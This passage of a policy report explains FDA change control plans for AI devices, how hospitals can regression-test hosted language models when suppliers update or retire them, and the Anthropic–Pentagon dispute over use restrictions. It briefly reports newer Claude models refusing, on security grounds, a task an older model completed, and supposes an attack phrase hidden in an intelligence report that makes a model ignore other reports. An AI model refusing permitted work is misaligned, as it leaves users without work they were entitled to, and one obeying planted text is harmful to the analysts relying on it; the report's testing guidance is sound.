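Congress gave the plans a firm legal basis on December 29, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA authorize a plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make changes consistent with the plan without a new submission. The FDA may require the plan to include labeling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. The section applies to every kind of device,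 and manufacturers don't have to use it. It mentions only 510(k) and premarket approval, but the FDA also accepts plans through De Novo classification under a different section of the act.

The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a separate draft for all devices in August 2024. It published the final AI guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on December 4, 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences from the 2023 draft. The FDA had widened the title from machine learning to AI and clarified when a failed test blocks a change.

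The edition now in force is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the law firm Knobbe Martens dates to August 18, 2025. The trade newsletter The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reports that the agency removed Biden-era references to AI policy. Such references in the December edition included a statement that the guidance promoted the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a definition of AI taken from a Biden executive order.

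The 2025 text seems to keep the substance of the December edition, which therefore remains a good guide to the details. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe a text with the same three-part plan, limits and six sets of examples, on the same pages. Manufacturers still have to consider unintended bias.

The guidance is a recommendation, but a company must follow its plan once the FDA has authorized it. The FDA treats the plan as part of the device. If the company departs from the plan, its product will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

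### The description of modifications

The first part of the plan lists the changes. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough for the company to verify and validate. At the webinar, Paulsen said that a plan should not list every change a manufacturer might make. "Retrain the model on new heart recordings to reduce false alarms, without losing more than a stated amount of sensitivity" might qualify, but "improve the model as technology advances" would be too vague.

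The FDA lists three kinds of change that may be suitable for a predetermined change control plan. A company can improve the device's measured performance by retraining it on new data of the same type. It can extend the device's inputs, for instance to data from another maker's scanner. It can also add a performance claim for a particular group of patients, such as people with a rare lung disorder, if the original authorization covered them and the company now has enough data.

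The manufacturer should also state how each change will reach users. It can be manual, meaning a person reviews the change or decides to release it, or automatic, with no person involved, as in software that keeps learning from patient data. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests setting limits on how much the software can change.

A change can apply everywhere the product is used or only at certain sites. For example, a company might adjust a program that recommends ventilator settings to suit each hospital's patients. The plan should then explain which local conditions justify a different version. Local changes could make the product more useful, but two hospitals that bought the same software might end up with different versions, and results from one would then be weaker evidence for the other.

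Finally, the company should say how often it expects to update the device. The answer could be once a year or continuously.

### The modification protocol

The second part sets out how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

- **Data management** covers where new data will come from, who will decide the correct answer for each case, and how the company will keep test data away from its developers. The data should represent the patients and settings the device is for. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
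- **Retraining** covers which parts of the model may change and what prompts the work. The trigger might be a certain amount of new data, or signs that incoming data no longer resemble the old.
- **Performance evaluation** covers the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. The company should compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and check that features it meant to leave alone still work.
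- **Update procedures** cover how the company will install the new version, revise the labeling, train users if necessary and watch for problems afterward. The FDA asks whether the company has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

The rule about test data resembles the Pentagon's rule for its independent test dataset, but here the manufacturer withholds the data from its own developers. This takes discipline, especially over several updates, because developers who see results on the same test set every quarter can gradually fit the model to it, even if they never see the data itself. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data.

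The protocol should produce the evidence that the company would otherwise send to the FDA with a new application. The company keeps that evidence in its own records, so the arrangement depends heavily on its quality system, the documented procedures it uses to design, test and correct its products. If the company's manufacturing controls don't meet the rules, the FDA must refuse a plan submitted for premarket approval. It can withhold a 510(k) clearance if the failings are likely to seriously endanger people's health.

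### The impact assessment

In the third part, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the unchanged device to versions that each include only one change, then explains how one change affects another and describes the effect of making them all.

Changes that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the maker of a bedside monitor plans to retrain its model to ignore brief disturbances in the signal, and also to add support for a cheaper blood-oxygen sensor. Each change might work well alone. But if the cheaper sensor produces more disturbances, the retrained model could misclassify a real emergency as noise, and testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

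The assessment should also cover parts of the device that contain no AI. An update that slows the model could delay an alarm even if it improves the model's answers.

### Linking each change to its tests

The FDA suggests a traceability table, with one row for each change and one column for each component of the protocol. The sample in the guidance contains only placeholders such as "Method A." Another example in the guidance concerns software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves the urgent ones up the radiologist's queue. Its maker plans two changes, and a simplified table for them might look like this:

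| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect more misplaced tubes | New X-rays, with tube positions confirmed by radiologists | Retrain on the new X-rays | Sensitivity reaches the target in the plan | Publish new performance figures |
| Work with more X-ray machines | X-rays from each added machine | None planned | Performance is statistically equivalent to that on the original machines | Add the machines to the compatibility list |

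The table makes gaps easy to see. An empty cell under "performance evaluation" means that the company has proposed a change without a way to test it. The table also stops a company from using one test for every change, since a test of whether the software finds more misplaced tubes doesn't measure how it performs on images from a machine the test didn't include.

### The limit of intended use

Under section 515C, every change in a plan has to stay within the device's intended use. The FDA also generally expects changes to stay within the indications for use, which specify the condition and patients the device is for, because it thinks most changes to the indications would be hard to judge in advance. It allows exceptions, such as a change specifying that the device can be used with an additional component.

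In the FDA's example of feeding-tube software, the manufacturer uses the same X-rays to train the software to spot a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the company still needs a new submission because the plan did not include it.

Another example is software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions for primary care providers. Under its plan, the maker can add smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specifications. It can't add a thermal camera, because the plan doesn't mention one, or release a version that tells patients directly whether to see a dermatologist, because that would create risks the plan doesn't address.

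### One device from plan to release

The FDA's example of patient monitoring software for places such as intensive care units shows the whole process. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms because they can lead nurses to ignore real ones.

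The plan is to retrain the model on more data. The new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate. Its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, must be no more than a fixed margin below the original's. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the plan requires 95% confidence that the new version's sensitivity is less than two percentage points lower.

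The manufacturer collects the data, retrains the model and tests both versions on 2,000 recorded episodes that its developers have not seen. The original catches 1,800 and the new version catches 1,796, a drop of 0.2 percentage points. A calculation that treats the two results as independent gives 95% confidence that the true drop is smaller than about 1.8 points, so the new version passes on sensitivity. False alarms fall from ten to six per bed per day, and the statistical test in the plan confirms the improvement.

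If the company ran 500 episodes and saw the same 0.2-point drop, it could rule out only drops larger than about 3.3 points, and the new version would fail. The plan should therefore fix the sample size, or at least the method for choosing it, before anyone sees the results.

Once the modified software passes, the company updates the labeling with the new performance figures, tells its users, records the change and releases the software without filing a new submission.

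In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and unexpectedly finds that it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. Sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged. To advertise the new ability, the company needs a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and the claim could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

A nurse might well prefer the second version, but a warning about the future needs different evidence from an alarm about the present, such as data on how far ahead it works and what staff do with the extra time. The FDA has not reviewed how the company would collect that evidence.

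### When a change fails its tests

The protocol should state that if a change fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it will record the result and not release the change. Baumhardt notes that the word "unresolvable" is new in the final guidance. A company may test again if its investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. A corrupted file or a broken test computer would presumably count.

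This is reasonable, but manufacturers could abuse it because they do the investigation themselves. As with the hospital's clean runs, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. An inadequate model with a 5% chance of passing one test has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. A buyer who sees that a change passed should ask how many times the manufacturer tested it.

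A company can also break its plan while making a change that is on the list. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its model for the planned group of patients but has to use a different reference standard, the method for establishing the correct answer. The FDA would require a new submission because it never agreed to that standard, even though the standard may be good.

Companies can always skip a planned change or submit it to the FDA in the ordinary way. Revising the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

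### What users learn about updates

The FDA recommends that companies tell users in the labeling that the device has a change control plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labeling should describe the change, the evidence behind it and how well the device now performs. It should not describe changes the company hasn't made yet, since a doctor might assume that the device already includes them.

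The public summary of the FDA's decision should also cover the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. The company can leave out trade secrets.

Some useful information appears only in the questions the FDA suggests manufacturers consider, such as whether users can decline an update, and whether the company will rerun patients' earlier data through the new version and tell doctors if the results differ meaningfully. A hospital with hundreds of patients under long-term monitoring would want to know both before buying the device.

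In August 2026, IMDRF, an international group of regulators, published its own principles, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). They suggest matching the notice to the change's effect on users. A release note may be enough for a minor update, while a major one may call for advance warning.

### Which version counts as the predicate

When a company compares its new device with an older one in a 510(k), section 515C requires it to use the older device as it was before any changes under that device's change control plan. If planned updates raised the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 94%, a competitor would still compare its product with the 90% version.

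The competitor's product is compared with the earlier version because that is the version whose evidence the FDA reviewed, though this might look lenient toward the competitor. If the monitor's sensitivity instead slipped to 88.5%, the same rule would prevent the competitor from using the decline to justify a weaker product. The updated monitor can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

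### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices authorized in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, four were for neurology and three for anesthesiology. IntuitionLabs, citing Innolitics, puts the share at 10.2% of new AI clearances by 2025. The two counts may cover different kinds of device, so they don't show that use of the plans fell.

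Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports similar findings by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*. They call the low use of plans a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They may be right, but a count of plans can't show how many companies had a change worth planning, since some products may work well enough as they are.

A plan on file also doesn't show that the company has used it. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs), has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the plan, which the FDA authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly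 clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The company also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

Those conditions are sensible, particularly keeping the original targets, because a company then can't lower its standards to fit the new model's performance.

### Are the plans too narrow?

The low numbers support the complaint that plans are too narrow to be worth writing. A manufacturer has to predict its changes, design the tests and choose the pass marks, perhaps years before it has the data. IMDRF acknowledges that this takes time and money and can delay a product's launch. If the company guesses wrong, it still needs a new submission.

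In October 2025, Paulsen advised companies to talk to the FDA early and give reviewers enough detail to be confident in the changes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *PCCPs*). She also said a plan should include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. IMDRF suggests that a company worried about its launch could add a plan later, with its first submission for a change. If the FDA and the company can't agree on a plan, the agency may still authorize the device without it.

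The FDA is right to insist on detail, since it can't judge a change that nobody has described. But this means plans will mostly help companies whose improvements are predictable, such as retraining on more data or supporting another scanner. A company that wants to replace its model with a different one will have a much harder time writing the tests in advance. Baumhardt identifies a narrower problem that the FDA could fix more easily. A company can use a Special 510(k), a streamlined application for changes to its own device, to revise an existing plan but not to establish one.

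### Can outsiders check a plan?

Buyers see much less of a plan than the FDA does. The agency recommends a public summary, but a company could describe its "performance requirements" in a sentence and treat the figures as confidential. Summaries of AI devices often omit other information too. Of the 168 in the 2024 count, only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. A hospital that serves mostly Black patients could not learn from the other 142 whether the data included any Black patients.

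Companies have a fair reason to protect their training methods, and FDA reviewers see details that the public doesn't. But an acceptance criterion such as "sensitivity will stay within two points of the original" is very useful to a hospital and would give competitors very little information about how the model works. Hospitals should ask for the acceptance criteria before they buy a device, and for the results each time the company updates it.

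### Small changes that add up

A device could also change so much over many permitted updates that it no longer resembles the one the FDA reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that keep learning.

For example, suppose each update lowers the monitor's sensitivity by 1.5 points, which is within the two-point margin, and the tests measure this exactly. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five updates in a row could pass while sensitivity fell from 90% to 82.5%. If it also compared each version with the original, as the FDA recommends, the second update would fail, because 87% is three points below the original.

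This protects only the performance that the company measures. Average sensitivity could hold steady while the monitor got worse for patients with pacemakers, and the company might miss the decline unless the plan included a test for them. IMDRF therefore says plans should include continued monitoring of cumulative changes and confirmation that the evidence still supports the device's intended use and level of risk.

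A later clearance can also move the baseline. If the monitor falls to 88.5% and its maker then files a new 510(k) for another change, the maker has to summarize its earlier updates and compare the device with the version that preceded them. The FDA does not intend to reassess whether each update was adequate, but it should be able to see the drop. If it still clears the device, 88.5% could become the new baseline for the two-point margin.

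## Change control when the supplier updates the model

A predetermined change control plan works because the company that writes it also makes the changes. When a hospital uses a hosted model, the supplier decides what to change and when, and the hospital may learn about a change from an email, a web page, or a nurse who notices that the model's drafts look different.

### What can change

A supplier can replace a model's weights with a new version, train the existing ones further, or store them at lower precision (quantization) to save money. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) add that a supplier might switch to a lighter model at busy times or move the same model to different hardware. Any of these changes can alter the model's answers.

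A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same, because suppliers can change the hidden instructions they put ahead of whatever the user types. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered hidden instructions on three occasions. Chauvin and colleagues report that two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Safety filters can also change. A stricter filter might block a discharge draft because it lists an opioid dose. Newer weights can also make the model refuse such a task. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small study of updates to Anthropic's Claude models, reports that three newer models returned empty data because of security concerns for a task that an older model had completed.

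Tools and settings change too. If the model can search the web, a change to the search tool could change which guidelines it finds. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the October 2026 version of its programming interface no longer accepts the settings that control how much answers vary, so an application that still sends them gets an error. The supplier can also retire a model version, after which every request to it fails.

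Chauvin and colleagues checked how often hosted models change without notice by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 models from 10 providers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words and flagged a change when the averages moved far outside their usual range. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. Monitoring one model this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

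They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 models, one on xAI's 14, and two on the four that Microsoft hosted on its Azure cloud. The OpenAI observations total 6.9 model-years. Dividing three by 6.9, as with the hospital's clean runs, gives an upper limit of about 0.43 changes per model per year, so the result doesn't rule out unannounced changes by OpenAI.

No provider confirmed any of the 37, and the method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. It also needs access to the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable models on one large marketplace provided them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap alternative that doesn't need them and was tried on 131 hosted models. The hospital could use either method to decide when to run a proper test of whether the drafts got worse, which neither method measures.

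### What the suppliers promise

Buyers usually protect themselves by requesting a fixed version by its exact name. For models it classes as generally available, Microsoft promises that the weights and programming interface won't change, and that security patches to the surrounding software won't affect outputs. The promise doesn't mention filters or tools, so a hospital should still ask about them. The two suspected changes on Azure may have come from hardware, in which case the weights could have stayed fixed.

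Model names need careful checking because some refer to a version that can change. Google Cloud, for example, offers aliases that move to the newest stable version automatically. In May 2026, "gemini-2.0-flash" was an alias and "gemini-2.0-flash-001" was a fixed version, so a programmer who left off "-001" would get automatic updates.

Suppliers eventually retire every fixed version. The table shows Anthropic's and OpenAI's retirement terms as of late 2026, and Microsoft's and Google's as of May 2026. Amazon's terms come from AWS's *Model lifecycle* and apply to models launched on its Bedrock service since September 7, 2026.

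| Company | Notice before retirement | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public models | Current models mostly have an earliest retirement date a year after launch |
| OpenAI | At least six months for general models and three for specialized ones; as little as two weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten the notice; some customers may be able to buy continued access |
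| Microsoft | At least 60 days, with the date normally set at launch for 18 months later | No extensions; emergency retirement possible |
| AWS | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | No automatic move to a new model; private arrangements possible |
| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version is out | New access stops a month before retirement |

Suppliers sometimes give little more than the minimum notice. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appear to be general models.

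The terms themselves can change. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page generally promised at least six months. Suppliers sometimes postpone dates. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* of September 2026, for example, gave an image model more than five extra months, but a hospital can't plan on such an extension.

The cloud company, as well as the model's developer, can decide when a model is retired and what replaces it. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Claude on Bedrock because Amazon sets its own. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and automatically moved many commercial customers to GPT-5.1. On Azure Government, its cloud for public agencies, Microsoft moved customers of the same version to GPT-4.1 where a matching service existed. After these moves, a hospital on the commercial cloud and a military staff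 on Azure Government that had shared test results on the old model could no longer assume they were using the same model.

Government customers also get less time to test the replacement model. They can test it on Microsoft's commercial cloud about 90 days before the old model retires, but on Azure Government only about 30 days before. A staff that can't put its reports on a commercial cloud would have to begin testing with made-up reports.

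### How much a new version changes

Researchers have measured changes between versions of commercial chatbots since 2023. In a more detailed recent study, *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items covering graduate-level knowledge, competition mathematics and instruction following. They ran every item 50 times on each model, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test supported the difference.

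From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three sets. It rose 7.3 points in mathematics, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the problems. In instruction following, 8.3% of items got worse even though the average rose 1.9 points. In every comparison where the average rose, at least 4.4% of items declined. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, they found no reliable changes.

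The next update, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the instruction-following score by 3.9 points under strict marking. When the marking program allowed small differences in formatting, the score fell by only 0.04 points. A nurse can read past an extra sentence above the medicine list, but hospital software that expects the list to start on the first line might drop the list.

*Test Before You Deploy* reports similar formatting trouble with Claude. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in the wrong programming language, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Sonnet 4 also wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but its attempt the next day failed one test. The paper suggests an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but a single failure is weak evidence, and ordinary variation between runs could explain it just as well.

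In Xu and Wu's results, the overall knowledge score rose with both updates, but the score on the 57 medical questions fell 3.2 points with the first and rose 6.2 with the second. Fifty-seven exam questions are weak evidence about discharge instructions, but these results show why a hospital shouldn't rely on a supplier's overall score.

Xu and Wu studied only one supplier. They also chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so an application with an easier task may see fewer changes. If a hospital could predict which cases an update will damage, it could test only those, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) suggests this will be difficult. One of the signals it examined, the drift in the probability of an answer, worked much better for some pairs of open-weight models than for others.

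### Writing a change plan for the discharge tool

The hospital can try to write all three parts of an FDA plan for its discharge tool: the description of modifications, the protocol and the impact assessment.

The hospital cannot complete the description of modifications, because it can list its own changes, such as new instructions or a Spanish version, but not the supplier's. At most, it could write that "the supplier will replace the model with a newer one," which is no more specific than "improve the model as technology advances." Asking the supplier may not help. For example, Microsoft names an official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers needed it.

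The hospital can list the events that will prompt a test: a retirement notice, a new version name, an alarm from change monitoring, or a jump in the number of corrections nurses make. This list is useful, but if the tool were a medical device, the FDA would presumably not accept it in place of a list of changes.

The hospital can still use most of the protocol as a regression test, which checks whether a new version has broken anything that used to work. It can collect past records, hide them from the people who write the tool's instructions, and set the pass marks in advance. It can't retrain the model, but if the new version fails, it can revise the tool's instructions, provided it then tests on fresh records.

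The hospital should keep the records, marks and test software on its own systems, because a supplier can withdraw its testing tools. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals product, which customers used to test models, to shut down on November 30, 2026. The hospital should also keep the original model's drafts, because once the supplier retires that model, the hospital will have nothing else to compare a new version with.

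### Running the regression test

Suppose the children's ward got approval to use the tool after the hospital first tested it. The supplier now announces a new version, and the hospital runs the old and new versions on 1,000 past discharges, 100 of them children's. Reviewers mark each draft acceptable or unacceptable without knowing which version produced it. Before the test, the hospital decides to accept the new version if it is 95% confident that the share of acceptable drafts has fallen by less than two percentage points.

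The new version does worse on 32 records and better on 28. The other 940 get the same mark from both versions. The net loss is four records in 1,000, or 0.4 points.

To allow for chance, let b be the number of records on which the new version is worse, c the number on which it is better, and n the total. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the change is approximately:

(c − b)/n − 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

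With these figures, the bound is −0.4 − 1.3, or about −1.7 points. That is within the two-point margin, so the new version passes.

Using the same records for both versions makes the test more precise, because an unusually difficult patient is difficult for both. If the hospital had tested the versions on different groups of 1,000 patients and found 95.0% and 94.6% of drafts acceptable, the bound would have fallen just below −2.0 and the new version would have failed.

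On the 100 children's records, the new version is worse on ten and better on two, a fall of eight points. On the 900 adults' records, it is worse on 22 and better on 26, a small gain. The hospital was about to approve an update that slightly improved results for adults and may have made them much worse for children.

This could be chance. If the two versions were equally good for children, 12 disagreements would favor the old version at least this strongly about 2% of the time. A hospital that looked at ten such groups after the test would have roughly an 18% chance of finding at least one result like this, even if the versions were equally good for every group. The hospital should therefore name the groups that matter, and set an acceptance criterion for each, before anyone sees the results.

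The groups also need enough records. Even if the 12 disagreements on children's records had split evenly, the lower bound would have been −5.7 points, far outside the two-point margin. If the versions disagree on 12% of children's records, the hospital needs about 810 children's records to meet that margin, even when the results are exactly tied. At four children discharged a day, collecting that many would take more than six months.

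A hospital without that many suitable records can set a wider margin for children, as long as it acknowledges that the evidence is weaker. It could add a rule that any new dosing error blocks the update, since a doubled dose and a missing phone number have equal weight in the count of 32. It could also have nurses write the children's instructions by hand until it has more data. Reporting only the average would be the worst option.

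The 32 records are also an unreliable list of what got worse. When Xu and Wu picked one run per item at random, only 87 of their 202 reliable declines went from right to wrong. Of the 175 items that went from right to wrong, only half were reliable declines. One run per record is enough to estimate the average, but the hospital should rerun the doubtful records several times on both versions before deciding what to fix.

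Marking the drafts takes longer than generating them. At ten minutes each, 2,000 drafts take 333 hours to mark, so two reviewers each working 20 hours a week would need 58 days. A 60-day notice period would leave them two days to fix any problems. Software that compares each medicine list with the record could do much of the marking, and the hospital should build it before a notice arrives.

### What remains of the impact assessment

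Each new version combines several of the supplier's changes, so the hospital can't assess them one at a time. If the children's drafts get worse, the hospital won't know whether the cause was new training data, a stricter filter or something else.

A buyer can still assess its own application when the supplier updates the model. Suppose it wants to introduce shorter instructions at the same time. While both models are available, it can test the old and new instructions on each. The shorter instructions might work well on the old model but cause the new one to omit follow-up appointments.

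The assessment should also cover how each change affects the people who depend on the tool. If the new version writes more fluently, nurses may check it less carefully, so more errors could reach patients even if the model makes no more than before. The hospital could plant mistakes in the new drafts, as it did in the original test, to see whether nurses still catch them.

### Choosing a remedy

A fixed version is easy to request, and any buyer whose application could hurt someone should use one. Microsoft advises customers to upgrade high-risk or regulated applications manually, with explicit certification. Its standard service lets a customer choose automatic upgrades when a new default version appears, automatic upgrades when the current version is retired, or no automatic upgrades. Under the last setting, the application stops working when its model version is retired. This is the safest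 setting for the discharge tool. Everyone will notice if the tool stops working, and nurses can write the instructions themselves, but they might not notice if it switched overnight to an untested model.

The main drawback of a fixed version is that known faults stay in it. Suppose attackers find a phrase that, hidden in an intelligence report, makes the model ignore every other report. The supplier might fix this by retraining, but that changes the weights, so the fix comes only with a new version. Until the staff switches to that version, it is using a model with a published weakness. A full regression test before the switch could leave it exposed for two months.

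Buyers need a faster way to switch versions when the current model is exposed to a known attack. The staff could spend a day testing the new version on the most dangerous known failures. If it passes, they could switch to it, have analysts read every original report for the time being, and finish the full test afterward. If it fails, they should turn the application off. The risk owner should approve this procedure in advance, because it means accepting a less tested model to escape a known attack.

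Longer notice is worth bargaining for because six months is enough to test, revise the instructions and test again, whereas 45 days may not cover one round. Suppliers have a reason to resist, since running old models uses computers they want for new ones, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring models. A single hospital probably has little influence. Retirement notice doesn't cover changes to filters, so the buyer has to ask for notice of those separately.

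In parallel running, both versions draft instructions for the same current patients, and nurses use only the old version's drafts. This gives better evidence than archived records, but it means paying for two models and marking twice as many drafts. At 40 discharges a day, 1,000 cases take 25 days, which barely fits a 30-day overlap.

The hospital may want to go back to the old version if problems appear after the switch. It can do so only while it still has access, which can end before the retirement date. On Bedrock, customers may lose access to a model awaiting retirement after 15 days without using it, so the hospital should keep sending the old version a few test records each day until it trusts the new one. Going back also restores any security weakness that the new version fixed.

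Once a supplier retires a model, the buyer depends on the supplier's goodwill. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it after some paying users objected, and set a final retirement date of February 13, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). A hospital can't count on similar objections to bring back a model it uses.

Some buyers can pay to delay the move. AWS provides a period of extended access for models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026 (*Model lifecycle (Legacy)*), during which customers should expect higher prices (*FoundationModelLifecycle*). Barking Iguana's blog post *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the extended-access rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $30 per million of output. At that rate, a draft that used 10,000 tokens of records and 1,000 of output would cost nine cents, far less than ten minutes of a reviewer's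 time.

A buyer who holds the weights has the most control and can rerun the model years later to investigate a harmful draft. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired models' weights, but that doesn't give customers access to them.

Choosing a model with public weights doesn't prevent unwanted changes if another company runs it. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, 34 affected open-weight models on other companies' computers. To control changes, the buyer has to run the model itself, which means paying for hardware, staff and security patching. It may also have to accept a less capable model, because suppliers rarely hand over the weights of their best ones. A military staff with its own secure computers and engineers might find that worthwhile, but most hospitals would have trouble finding people to do the work.

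## Whether a supplier may restrict or withdraw a model

A company that hosts a model can also restrict how customers use it. It can forbid a use in the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or close a customer's account. The Pentagon regards that power as a threat to the troops who depend on the model. In medicine, regulators expect a manufacturer to state the limits of its product and to recall it if it proves dangerous. In 2026 the dispute over military AI reached the White House and two federal courts.

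### What Memorandum 11 requires

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, that ordered faster purchasing, also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table paraphrases the memorandum's definitions and applies them to the intelligence staff's summarizing application.

| Term | Meaning | In the summarizing application |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | A complete summary arrives by 6 a.m. on a normal night |
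| Robustness | The system maintains its performance as circumstances vary, even outside the intended conditions | The summary is still usable on a night with garbled reports and three times the usual number |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behavior toward a given set of objectives | Someone can get the model to put the commander's priorities first |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system and its results, and correct it when necessary | Analysts can notice a missing report and hold back the summary |

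The definitions don't specify who does the steering or correcting. With a hosted model, the supplier does most of the steering through training, and the staff does the rest through instructions.

A separate White House rule requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether approval could excuse a shutdown or only a modification. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the prior-approval condition to disabling and degrading as well.

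The rule is about the supplier's ability to restrict or withdraw a model. A contract can make switching off a hosted model a breach, but the supplier's engineers would still be able to do it. To remove that ability, the government would have to run the model on computers it controls, and it would still depend on the supplier for fixes.

The memorandum binds agencies, so a supplier takes on these duties only by signing a contract that contains them. A private hospital has no duties under the memorandum.

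Agencies must also terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. "Repeatedly" suggests that a single dispute isn't enough, although a company that puts the same restriction in every contract might qualify. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence, and must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

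Besides the update to Directive 3000.09, the memorandum gave agencies until September 3, 2026, to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for computing resources that should include a test range for AI. By October 3 they had to revise their procurement processes, write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance, and submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could fill the gap left by the Pentagon's AI test manual, which excludes generative models.

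The update to the directive still appears to be missing, and it is unclear how many of the other documents exist. The annex is meant to be secret, and White House officials review the strategy and the test methods before publication, so an agency could have met its deadline even if none of these are public. For now, a contracting officer who wants to apply the rule on shutdowns has only the memorandum's one sentence to work from.

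### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rule followed a dispute that was already in court. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The local station WFMD reports that in January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic refused to allow use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons.

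Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes the limits a little more narrowly. Anthropic wanted contract safeguards against certain uses associated with mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that defense software must be available for every lawful purpose.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." If both sides meant the same thing by these terms, they disagreed mainly about who should decide whether such uses are allowed.

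The Pentagon and the supplier may not have meant the same thing by "fully autonomous". Directive 3000.09 permits, after senior review, a weapon that a person activates and that then selects its own targets. The Pentagon could say that such a weapon involves a human because someone switched it on, while a supplier could call it fully autonomous.

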